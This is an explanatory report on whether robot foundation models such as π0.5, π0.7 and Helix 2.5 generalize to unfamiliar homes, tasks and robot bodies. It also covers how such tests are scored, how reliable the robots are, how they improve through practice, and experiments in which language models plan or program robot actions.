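A robot can cope with one kind of change, such as a new object, and fail at another, such as a new room. It may easily pick up an unfamiliar mug, because mugs are much alike, but be unable to put it in the dishwasher of a new kitchen because its gripper can't pull the door handle. Black and colleagues list unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard to open among the persistent problems of their model π0.5.

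Doing a long task well doesn't guarantee that the skill will carry over to new settings either. Figure showed a robot controlled by its Helix 02 model walking to a dishwasher and unloading it during an unbroken four-minute run. But according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the model relied on data from the places where the robot would later work.

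### π0.5 in homes it had not trained in

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from sources such as other robots and the web.

The company then tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently in each home. All the tasks had appeared in the training data, so the test covered new rooms and objects but not new tasks.

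In a second experiment, Black and colleagues tested how much the variety of homes matters by training versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version had the same number of unique samples, so the versions trained on more locations did not have more data. Scores in mock kitchens and bedrooms generally rose with the number of training locations.

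For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on recordings from the test rooms. It did about as well as the model trained on 104 other locations, so for these chores, being in an unfamiliar room barely reduced the robot's performance. But training in many homes wasn't enough by itself. The model did much worse without the recordings of other robots and the other supporting data, even if it had trained in the test rooms.

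To test new objects, they put five items on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one of them. The right item was farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence gives the success rates with different parts of the training data removed:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
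|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory recordings of other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without recordings of fixed robot arms in homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns cover different tasks, so the first row doesn't show that unfamiliar objects are easier. With unfamiliar objects, the robot only had to put things such as a funnel or safety goggles in a drawer, while the column for familiar objects averages a drawer task and a sink task. Comparing the rows is more informative. Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but added 20 percentage points with unfamiliar ones, probably because pictures and captions had taught the model what a funnel looks like.

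### π0.7 with new tasks and new arms

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, tested Physical Intelligence's later model of the same name in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, for example to tidy items away or clean up a spill. π0.7 followed a far larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 did. The score counts each instruction separately, so it doesn't show how often the robot completed a whole sequence.

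Physical Intelligence tested new tasks at two levels of difficulty. The robot did some short tasks on request, such as pushing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones, although the company had collected no robot data for them. It failed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on request, because that takes several stages and up to five minutes.

For such tasks a person talked the robot through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on these spoken instructions to take the person's place. The robot did roughly as well with this model as with a human coach, without anyone teleoperating it. Coaching could make new tasks much less work to teach, as long as the robot can already do each step.

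The variety of tasks in the training data mattered here too. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model got much worse at new short tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm.

To test π0.7 on a new body, Physical Intelligence used two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the arms it normally uses. The company had recorded plenty of laundry folding on its small robots but none on the UR5e. Before each stage of the job, a separate image model drew a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which π0.7 used as a goal. The robot folded a T-shirt in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, while the people who recorded the training data had usually tilted the gripper.

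For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, tried the same task three times each. They had never folded a shirt with these arms, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is a fair comparison of first attempts, but people improve quickly with practice, so a laundry business would need a higher success rate. Every shirt also started flat on the table, so the robot did not have to find the corners in a heap.

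Across these experiments, Ai and colleagues put success at 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar ones. They add that it is hard to be sure what is unfamiliar, because the training data is so large that related skills may appear in it under another label. For example, it included air fryers and similar appliances in videos of people and in outside datasets. They argue that recombining known skills is what matters in practice. That is true for requests that resemble something in the data, but it gives little reason to expect success at a job with an unusual kind of contact, such as freeing a rusted bolt.

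### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the largest test so far of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, and sent in its Figure 03 robot with a new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had three chores, with rules that Infobae describes in detail:

- **Tidying a living room:** it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
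- **Folding towels:** the four corners of each towel had to end up within an inch of each other, with at most three minutes per towel.
- **Making a bed:** the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth.

The robot had to finish the whole chore, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes and did not use test results to choose it. Figure set the test objects aside before the experiments, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that these objects did not appear in the chore recordings. The tests used the sofas and beds already in each home.

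爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A version of the model that was not pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. Both versions had the same network design and were trained on the same recordings of the three chores, and the judges did not know which version was running.

Figure calls the result zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new. It had collected training data for all three chores elsewhere. Such chores also appear in Index, which people record with a phone app and wearable cameras. Figure says that none of them makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but Index is very large. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's video would be more than 900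 hours.

The 9% is also a low baseline, because that version started from random values and learned only from the chore recordings. Most competing models start from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 did. The comparison shows that Index is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than starting from a vision-language model.

According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data, and it needed half as much data for the chores. If Figure scored both models the same way, Helix 02 also failed in over 40% of attempts at that site, so many of Helix 2.5's failures may come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes. Figure could check this by training a copy of the model in a few of the 30 homes, as Black and colleagues did with their control.

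Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### Tests that the developers don't control

Physical Intelligence and Figure chose the rooms, objects and comparison models for their own tests. Shared benchmarks leave developers far fewer of these choices, and the results have been less favorable.

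RoboArena, a project that began in 2025, compares models on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities and research institutes use the same type of robot arm, but each chooses the scene and the instruction. They run two models on the same task without knowing which is which, then judge which did better. The organisers combine these judgments into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. Their first study used more than 600 such comparisons of seven models.

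Developers can't easily prepare for this test, because they don't know which objects an evaluator in another city will use. However, the test only ranks models against each other, so a model that fails nine times out of ten still comes first if the others fail more often. The test also can't measure whether skills carry over to other robots, since every site uses the same arm.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer chores in simulation. In 2025 it set 50 household tasks and gave every team 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations of them. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit. The robots had trained on the same tasks, so the low score mainly reflects the difficulty of long chores rather than of new tasks.

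LIBERO-Plus, also from 2025, starts from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which the best models score about 95%. It changes one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position or the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera angle or the starting position cut that score to below 30% in some cases. Changing the instruction made little difference because the models largely ignored it and did what they had learned to do in that scene.

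Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for the same fault. They told it to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish tray, the opposite of what its training data showed. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models.

Newer models also seem to lose less performance when conditions change. The VLA that Ma, Chen and colleagues extended with prediction lost about 25 percentage points, though this drop is not directly comparable with the one in LIBERO-Plus because the models and the changes were different.

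### How a test can flatter a robot

How a test is scored can affect the result as much as the robot does. In Black and colleagues' dish task, the robot earned one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each it placed in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would have scored 50%.

Figure's whole-task rule avoids this, but it also makes differences between models look larger. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and its chance of success is the same for each one. The chance of clearing the room is then

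*P* = *p*¹⁴

where *p* is the chance of putting away a single toy. A robot with *p* = 0.84 clears the room in about 9% of attempts, and one with *p* = 0.96 in about 56%. Those happen to be Figure's two overall results, so a sixfold gain could come from an improvement of 12 percentage points per toy. The owner cares about the whole room, but the rate per toy says more about how much the robot's skill has improved. Good reports would give both.

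Small numbers of trials leave a lot to chance. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. For Figure's test, which had 237 successes in 420 attempts, the same calculation gives 52% to 61%. That range is too narrow for a claim about homes in general, because the test covered only 30 homes, all from one region, and attempts in the same home share the same bed, carpet and lighting.

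Developers also decide which attempts count. Black and colleagues removed attempts they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. That is reasonable when comparing two models, since a broken motor is not evidence of how well either one works. But if a robot breaks down in 2 of 12 attempts and succeeds in 8 of the rest, the published success rate is 80%, while its owner would see 67%.

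Familiar objects and convenient starting positions can raise a score without anyone intending it. For example, towels bought from the same shop as the training towels barely test whether a robot can handle new objects. Figure's check of its test objects addresses this problem. Its robot also started each attempt from a different arrangement, and both models faced the same set of arrangements. By contrast, the shirts that π0.7 folded always started flat.

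### What a convincing test would look like

In a convincing test of adaptation to unfamiliar rooms, someone other than the developer would choose the homes after the developer had frozen the model. The homes would vary more than 30 rentals in one region do. The robot would handle the residents' own dishes, toys and bedding wherever the residents had left them, whereas Figure tested with objects it had set aside itself.

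The tester should also choose the chores, from a long list that the developer has not seen. Some should be absent from the training data, as far as anyone can tell, and the results should list those separately. Otherwise a robot that can do only three heavily practised chores, even if it can do them in any home, could be mistaken for one that can do whatever chore is needed.

Three comparisons would show why a robot fails:

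- The same model with training data from some of the test homes would show how much the unfamiliar room costs.
- A skilled person teleoperating the same robot would show what the arms and grippers can do at all.
- A second visit, after the residents have moved the furniture, would show whether the robot copes with ordinary changes.

In a test of whether a robot can work in unfamiliar homes, the number of homes matters more than the number of attempts in each. If a robot did its chores in all of 30 randomly chosen homes, the tester could be about 95% confident that it would succeed in at least 90% of similar homes, because a robot that succeeds in only 90% of homes would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. If it succeeded in all of ten homes, the tester could claim with the same confidence only that it would succeed in at least about 74% of similar homes.

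## Whether robots can become reliable and fast enough

A robot that can do a chore in any home still has to do it reliably, day after day, and quickly enough to be worth its price. Demonstration videos show little about reliability or speed. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts at the Robot Olympics tasks. A robot with that success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three takes, and a video of the successful take looks the same as one from a robot that never fails. Epoch AI describes most robot demonstrations as short, heavily edited clips, which is why Figure's uncut hour of parcel sorting stood out.

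### How small failure rates add up

The calculation for tidying 14 toys applies to any task that one failed step would ruin. With *n* steps and a success rate of *p* at each, the chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

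A robot that gets each step right 99 times in 100 fails at nearly 40% of 50-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it could fail only about one step in 5,000.

The sum changes if the robot can fix its mistakes. If it recovers from a share *r* of its failures, its effective success rate per step becomes

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

If *p* is 99% and *r* is one half, *p*′ is 99.5%, and the robot finishes 78% of 50-step tasks. If it recovers from nine mistakes in ten, *p*′ is 99.9% and it finishes 95%. Recovering from nine mistakes in ten therefore raises the completion rate as much as making mistakes ten times rarer.

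Generalist says its GEN-1 robot, while sorting car parts into kits, adjusts when a knock leaves a washer badly placed in its gripper. The robot may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into its slot to shift the grip, or use its other hand. The company says this behaviour lies well outside the training data. It also warns that improvising can be a liability, because a customer may not want the robot to do whatever it comes up with, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents when the bag holds eggs rather than socks.

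Recovery also takes time, and the robot has to notice that something went wrong. Some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone. The formula also assumes that a failed first try doesn't make the second less likely to work. If a plug missed its socket because the camera misjudged the distance, the next attempt may miss in the same way.

### What it takes to show 99.9%

To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a developer needs to see about 3,000 successes in a row. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get that far only about 5% of the time. If the robot fails once during the test, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts in total.

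For a task that takes ten minutes, 3,000 attempts would take one robot three weeks, working day and night. Strictly, the developer would have to repeat them after every change to the model. Robots in paid work build up evidence much faster. Amazon's Robin fleet handles 3,000 parcels in under a minute at its peak rate.

### A slower robot that works longer hours

Slowness is easier to make up for than failure. For example, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel-hub bearings, uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load parts at 15 workstations. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots handle more than ten types of part and succeed over 98% of the time. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load one part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

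A robot that takes 37.5 seconds a part loads 96 parts an hour, while a person loads 240. If the robot works 20 hours a day, it loads 1,920 parts, as many as the person loads in an eight-hour shift. At a 98% success rate, however, about 38 of those attempts fail, or one every half hour.

Somebody has to deal with the failures that the robot can't fix itself. City News Service gives no figure for how long this takes, but the cost depends heavily on it. The table assumes that all 15 robots work 20 hours a day and that every failure needs a person:

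| Success rate | Failures a day, 15 robots | Help needed at 1 minute each | Help needed at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 576 | 9.6 hours | 48 hours |
| 99% | 288 | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 99.9% | 29 | 0.5 hours | 2.4 hours |

The robots would replace 15 shifts, or 120 hours of work. If each failure took five minutes to fix, people would spend 48 hours a day helping the robots, and two or three helpers would have to be present at all times. Each robot would also stand idle for more than three hours a day and would no longer match the worker's output. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would eliminate most of this help and idle time without making the robots any faster.

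AtomBite rents out a robot that packs takeaway orders for $2,200 to $2,900 a month, according to an announcement carried by Fortune (2026). If a factory robot cost the same and replaced a worker paid $3,520 a month ($20 an hour for 22 eight-hour shifts), it would save $620 to $1,320. That would pay for 31 to 66 hours of human help, or two to five minutes per failure at a 98% success rate. The savings at ZhaoFeng would probably be smaller, because humanoids cost more than packing arms and Chinese factory wages are lower.

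The robots are also far from working 20 hours a day. After a year they had run for around 1,000 hours and completed more than 60,000 parts. It is unclear whether the 1,000 hours are a total or a figure for each robot, but even if each robot ran that long, it averaged less than three hours a day. If they are a total, the robots averaged about one part a minute, well below their stated speed.

Running a robot for long hours helps less on a line where each station waits for the one before it. A robot that needs 37.5 seconds would hold up a line that moves every 15 seconds, unless the factory stockpiles parts overnight or uses several robots per station. ZhaoFeng's next goal is a loading time of 15 seconds. Fixed arms can already do a cycle in 10 seconds, but they are hard to adapt in a factory that often changes products.

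The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) has a person operate its robot, AIR, during the first shifts. The robot learns from the recordings until it can do the job itself, typically within a month, and the operator then stays on hand for anything it hasn't seen. The company claims that an earlier two-armed machine handled cables with 98% reliability for an electronics manufacturer that had asked for 90%. The manufacturer must therefore have already expected people to deal with some failures.

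### How a robot learns from its own attempts

ZhaoFeng's robots couldn't grip parts steadily when they arrived, and needed about 15,000 training grasps. According to City News Service, success rose above 98% only with data from the production line, with its oil stains and changing light. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, learning from a robot's own work has recently become practical on a large scale.

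A policy that only copies people can at best do as well as they did, and it gets no practice at correcting its own mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence adds practice to a VLA:

1. **Learn from people.** The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on recordings of the particular task.
2. **Try the task.** The robot works on its own, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
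3. **Learn to judge progress.** A second network, the value function, learns from all these attempts to estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as very far from done.
4. **Label the movements.** The software compares the estimates before and after each stretch of movement.
5. **Train the policy again.** The model trains on good and bad stretches alike, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. On the real task, the model always receives the positive label.

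The advantage in steps 4 and 5 measures how much better a stretch went than expected. Leaving out some scaling, it is

*A* = *L*before − *L*after − *N*

where *L* is the estimated number of time steps left and *N* is the number the robot has just used. Suppose the value function estimates 500 steps at first and 420 after the robot has used 50, which takes one second. The advantage is 500 − 420 − 50 = 30, so that second went better than expected. If the shirt slips and the estimate rises to 520, the advantage is −70. A stretch gets the positive label if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task. Human corrections always get it, on the assumption that experts correct well.

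The labels let the model learn from failures without copying them. Amin and colleagues tried a more common method, giving less weight to poor stretches. With it, the robot still succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly.

The method helped most on the hardest tasks. With varied laundry and double espressos, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts. For T-shirts and shorts, they ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. Success rose above 90% after the first round, and after the second the robots finished 50% more items an hour than before practice.

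Practice can also correct a specific mistake. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a certain position. After two rounds of 600 attempts from that position, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, which is good evidence that it rarely gets stuck. But a success rate above 90% still means an occasional spoiled drink, which an office can tolerate more easily than a factory line can. During practice, people also had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. Xiao and colleagues' coding agents automated the judging and the resets on their test tasks, which could reduce this labour.

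### Threading a shoelace

Shoelaces are a harder test because they bend and the robot has to hit each eyelet to within millimetres. *GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, started from a general model that had copied every recording of people lacing shoes with the robot. It succeeded in 45.7% of attempts. The researchers then improved it in three stages:

- **Filtering the recordings** raised success to 61.6%. A network trained on successes and failures estimated how far along the task was at each moment, and the software removed stretches where the estimate fell sharply, such as when the operator missed the eyelet.
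- **Mirroring the recordings** raised it to 72.7%. The software swapped left and right in the images, movements and instructions, which produced extra examples for both arms.
- **Practice on the real robot** raised it to 83.3%.

More than two thirds of the improvement came from better use of the existing recordings, before the robot practised at all.

Reinforcement learning in the practice stage needed variation, but lacing is so precise that random wrist movements almost never put the lace through the hole. A model that uses flow matching turns random numbers into a movement, so the researchers trained a small network to choose those starting numbers rather than pick them at random. The robot could then try different movements that all resembled real lacing. It first made 673 tries to train the network that scores the movements, and the tested version then practised for roughly 120 more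 attempts.

The robot's success rate over its most recent 24 attempts fell at the start of practice, then climbed above 90%. Its success rate in a separate test was lower, at 83.3%, but luck could explain much of the gap because 24 attempts is a small sample. The researchers also report that the robot's behaviour could drift during practice.

The trained robot recovered from many errors. When the lace missed the eyelet, it tried again. If it held the lace too far from the tip, it laid the lace on the shoe and gripped it again. Epoch AI estimated that the robot was still about five times slower than a person.

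### Practice with fewer trials and less delay

Xu and colleagues point out that every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears the machine, so much of the work in 2026 has tried to learn more from each attempt. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) write that VLAs straight from pretraining "consistently fall short" of the reliability that real use requires. Like Xu and colleagues, they train a small network to adjust the large model's movements. Their robot learned to route a string of lights and plug it in, pot a pool ball and put a flower into a wine bottle.

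*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a robot policy using feedback from a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation learning to 75.1% after reinforcement learning. The gain over π0.5, which reached 61.4% on the same tasks, was smaller. The robot still failed about half the time at one of the four tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place.

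A fast robot may act on a camera image that is already out of date. One remedy, real-time chunking, plans the next group of movements while the robot carries out the current one, and joins the two smoothly. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a small network that uses the newest camera image to correct each planned movement just before the robot makes it. The network learns by practice, which is meant to make the robot more reliable without slowing its reactions.

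### Robots that run all day

A long run, unlike separate trials, tests whether the robot gets into a position it can't get out of. In 2025 the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics had two robot arms fold cloth napkins for 24 hours without human help. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Dyna says that other AI models often run into errors a few hours into a shift, and that someone then has to fix the problem while the robot stands still.

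Dyna claims that its robot folded napkins with a 99.4% success rate at 60% of human speed. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports more than 700 napkins, and *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports more than 850. Either way, only four or five napkins went wrong, and none stopped the robot. These failures matter much less than those in the ZhaoFeng calculation, because a badly folded napkin can go back on the pile.

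The claim that the robot works at 60% of human speed is less impressive than it sounds. It folded a napkin about every 100 to 125 seconds, so the comparison assumes that a person needs a minute or more. Pierce describes four folds per napkin, and a practised worker could probably do that faster. If the comparison is fair, though, a robot running around the clock does the work of almost two people on eight-hour shifts.

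Dyna has since moved from tests to paid work. Its robots fold laundry in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. Cloth suits robots because it is hard to damage and small errors matter little.

The table lists five unbroken runs that Generalist has published for GEN-1, only one of which has more attempts than Dyna's. The last column shows how low the true success rate could be, at 95% confidence, if every attempt in the run succeeded:

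| Task | Attempts in a row without intervention | Success rate of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.8% |
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 200 | 98.5% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 97.0% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% |

Only the block run is long enough to show a rate clearly above 99%, and packing blocks is the simplest of these tasks. The calculation also assumes that Generalist didn't pick out its best runs. A robot with a 99% success rate has about a 13% chance of succeeding 200 times in a row, so a company that tried about eight times could expect one such run.

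GEN-1 is also faster than earlier models. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes, timed from the first touch to the last fold. It puts a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds. The model learned partly from its own practice and can work faster than its demonstrations. Generalist also credits its recordings of people wearing sensors for the speed, because teleoperators can't feel what they touch and therefore work slowly. The company acknowledges that the robot is still too slow or unreliable for some tasks.

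The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* finds none of the GEN-1 tasks very complex but calls it notable that the robots worked reliably for hours. It considers Physical Intelligence's laundry folding, in a home the robot had never seen, more impressive as a test of novelty. In Generalist's own results, reliability drops when a skill is new, and GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts after a single demonstration. Wired journalists who watched the robots also noticed the inconsistency, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*.

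## Whether skill at reasoning carries over to physical work

The robots that run for hours without help learned to do so by practising particular movements. Over the same years, language models have become much better at reasoning, mostly without physical training. If that skill carries over to physical work, robots could improve as quickly as language models do, which would support the view that AI doing research will speed up robotics. Otherwise, robots will still need the data, touch and practice that the other views call for.

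### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults in intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have had up to a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, so people do both without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find it hard and wrongly assume that it must be hard for machines too.

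Researchers have since offered other explanations, and each predicts a different remedy:

- If the cause is missing data, because the web contains a great deal of reasoning but hardly any record of force and touch, more physical data should close the gap.
- If the cause is real-time control, because the world keeps moving while a large model computes its answer, robots should do much better when the world waits for them.
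- If the cause is unforgiving errors, because a programmer can rerun a failed program but nobody can undrop a glass, robots should do much better when they can undo their mistakes.

The evolutionary age of a skill is a poor guide to how well robots perform it. Walking is far older than tool use, but robots walk better than they use tools. Moravec's account explains why people underestimate physical skill better than it explains why machines lack it. Experiments in which language models command robots have begun to test the other three explanations.

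### Hours of digital work, but no such measure for robots

METR rates AI systems by their time horizon. It measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *P* is the model's chance of success, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimates the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

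There doesn't appear to be a comparable time horizon for robots. Epoch AI's ratings use human working time only to judge speed. A time horizon is useful only if robots succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, but in physical work the kind of contact matters more than the duration. A person threads a shoelace through an eyelet in seconds, but ByteDance's robot failed at this far more often than Dyna's failed at folding napkins, which takes longer. Dyna's 24-hour run doesn't show a 24-hour horizon, because the robot repeated one short task hundreds of times.

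METR also tests each general model on many different tasks and gives every model identical files. Most robot results, by contrast, come from models that developers fine-tuned for the task, and two laboratories can't easily set up the same physical task, because the result depends on the gripper, the lighting and the wear on the parts. For household robots, Epoch AI considers the range of chores a robot can do more important than its speed or reliability at any one of them, and a time horizon doesn't measure range.

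Counting steps instead of hours would solve part of the problem. A robot that gets 95% of its steps right would have a horizon of about 14 steps, and one that gets 99% right would have a horizon of about 69. But this assumes that steps are about equally hard, and one hard stage can stop a robot even in a short task. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on simulated robots and found that different agents tend to fail in the same place. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% by chance.

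### Delivering butter and programming a robot dog

Many robots use a language model to decide what to do and a VLA to carry out the movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested only the decision-making. Their company, Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot without arms, which had to deliver butter to somebody in the building. The robot's own software planned paths and avoided obstacles, while the model chose commands such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message. Each model tried the whole delivery and five parts of it, five times each. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the building did the same by remote control.

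| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to contain butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in legs of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

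People averaged 95% across the six tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, averaged 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 30%. xAI's Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. When planning routes, models chose points in a straight line towards the goal, even through walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed the 60% to luck. None of these failures involved touching anything, so language models still need to get better at thinking as well as movement. However, all the models date from 2025, and newer ones might do much better.

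Google DeepMind also trains versions of Gemini for embodied reasoning, meaning reasoning about physical scenes and what a robot should do in them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 completed 8 of 30 Butter-Bench runs (27%), while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12 of 30. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training doesn't seem to help much with practical situations, but the evidence is limited because each model had only 30 runs. ER 1.5 also responds about as fast as Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may be an adapted version of that model rather than of 2.5 Pro. In another Andon Labs test, which uses no robot, AI agents draw floor plans from photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a perfect plan scores 1 and people score about 0.59 on part of the test, so a middling score there can be as good as a person's.

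In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the language model Claude helped people program a robot. The company randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Both teams had to connect a computer to a four-legged robot, read its camera and laser distance sensor, write a program to steer it, and make it fetch a beach ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six after a hint from the organisers. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

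In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy used Claude Opus 4.1, which could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch* (2026), they gave the work to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

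Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but controlled it poorly. People steering by hand had managed to bring it back with practice, because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. The experiment also did not test the hardest part of robot control, because the robot could already walk.

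### Coding agents that control arms

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could write programs for simulated robot arms. The seven tasks included stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, with 100 trials for each. For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote and debugged programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched this when it had to write a program in one go from basic functions, such as one that computes the joint angles for a given gripper position.

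The models did better when people supplied ready-made functions for larger parts of the task, so the engineers who wrote such functions deserve some of the credit for similar earlier results. Fu and colleagues then built a system that checks the result of each program, revises it, compares several candidate programs and reuses functions from earlier successes. Using only basic functions and those it had collected, the system matched or beat the programs written by people on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favours the system, because the programs written by people could not be revised during a trial.

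The models did worse when shown camera images directly than when given text reports alone. They did better when another model described in words what had changed in the scene. Fu and colleagues suspect that developers rarely train models on program code and pictures of physical actions together.

An agent can also steer the arm directly instead of writing a program. In *World Action Agent*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general model from Google. The model receives close-up images of the gripper and the object from two perpendicular directions. It proposes a position for the gripper, and planning software overlays a translucent picture of the arm there and checks whether the arm can reach it. The model can revise the proposal before the arm moves. After the move, it can correct a small error by dragging the object in the image to where it should be.

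Without any training on robots, this agent succeeded in 28.9% of attempts at simulated tasks with swapped object positions or changed instructions. π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence, reached 12.8% in an earlier study of the same tasks. VLAs handle such changes worst, and π0.5 scored almost zero whenever the instruction changed. The agent's success rate rose to 75.6% when it could consult written procedures and pictures that other AI agents had extracted from expert videos of different tasks. Each attempt takes about two and a half minutes and 31 calls to the model, which is too slow for most paid work.

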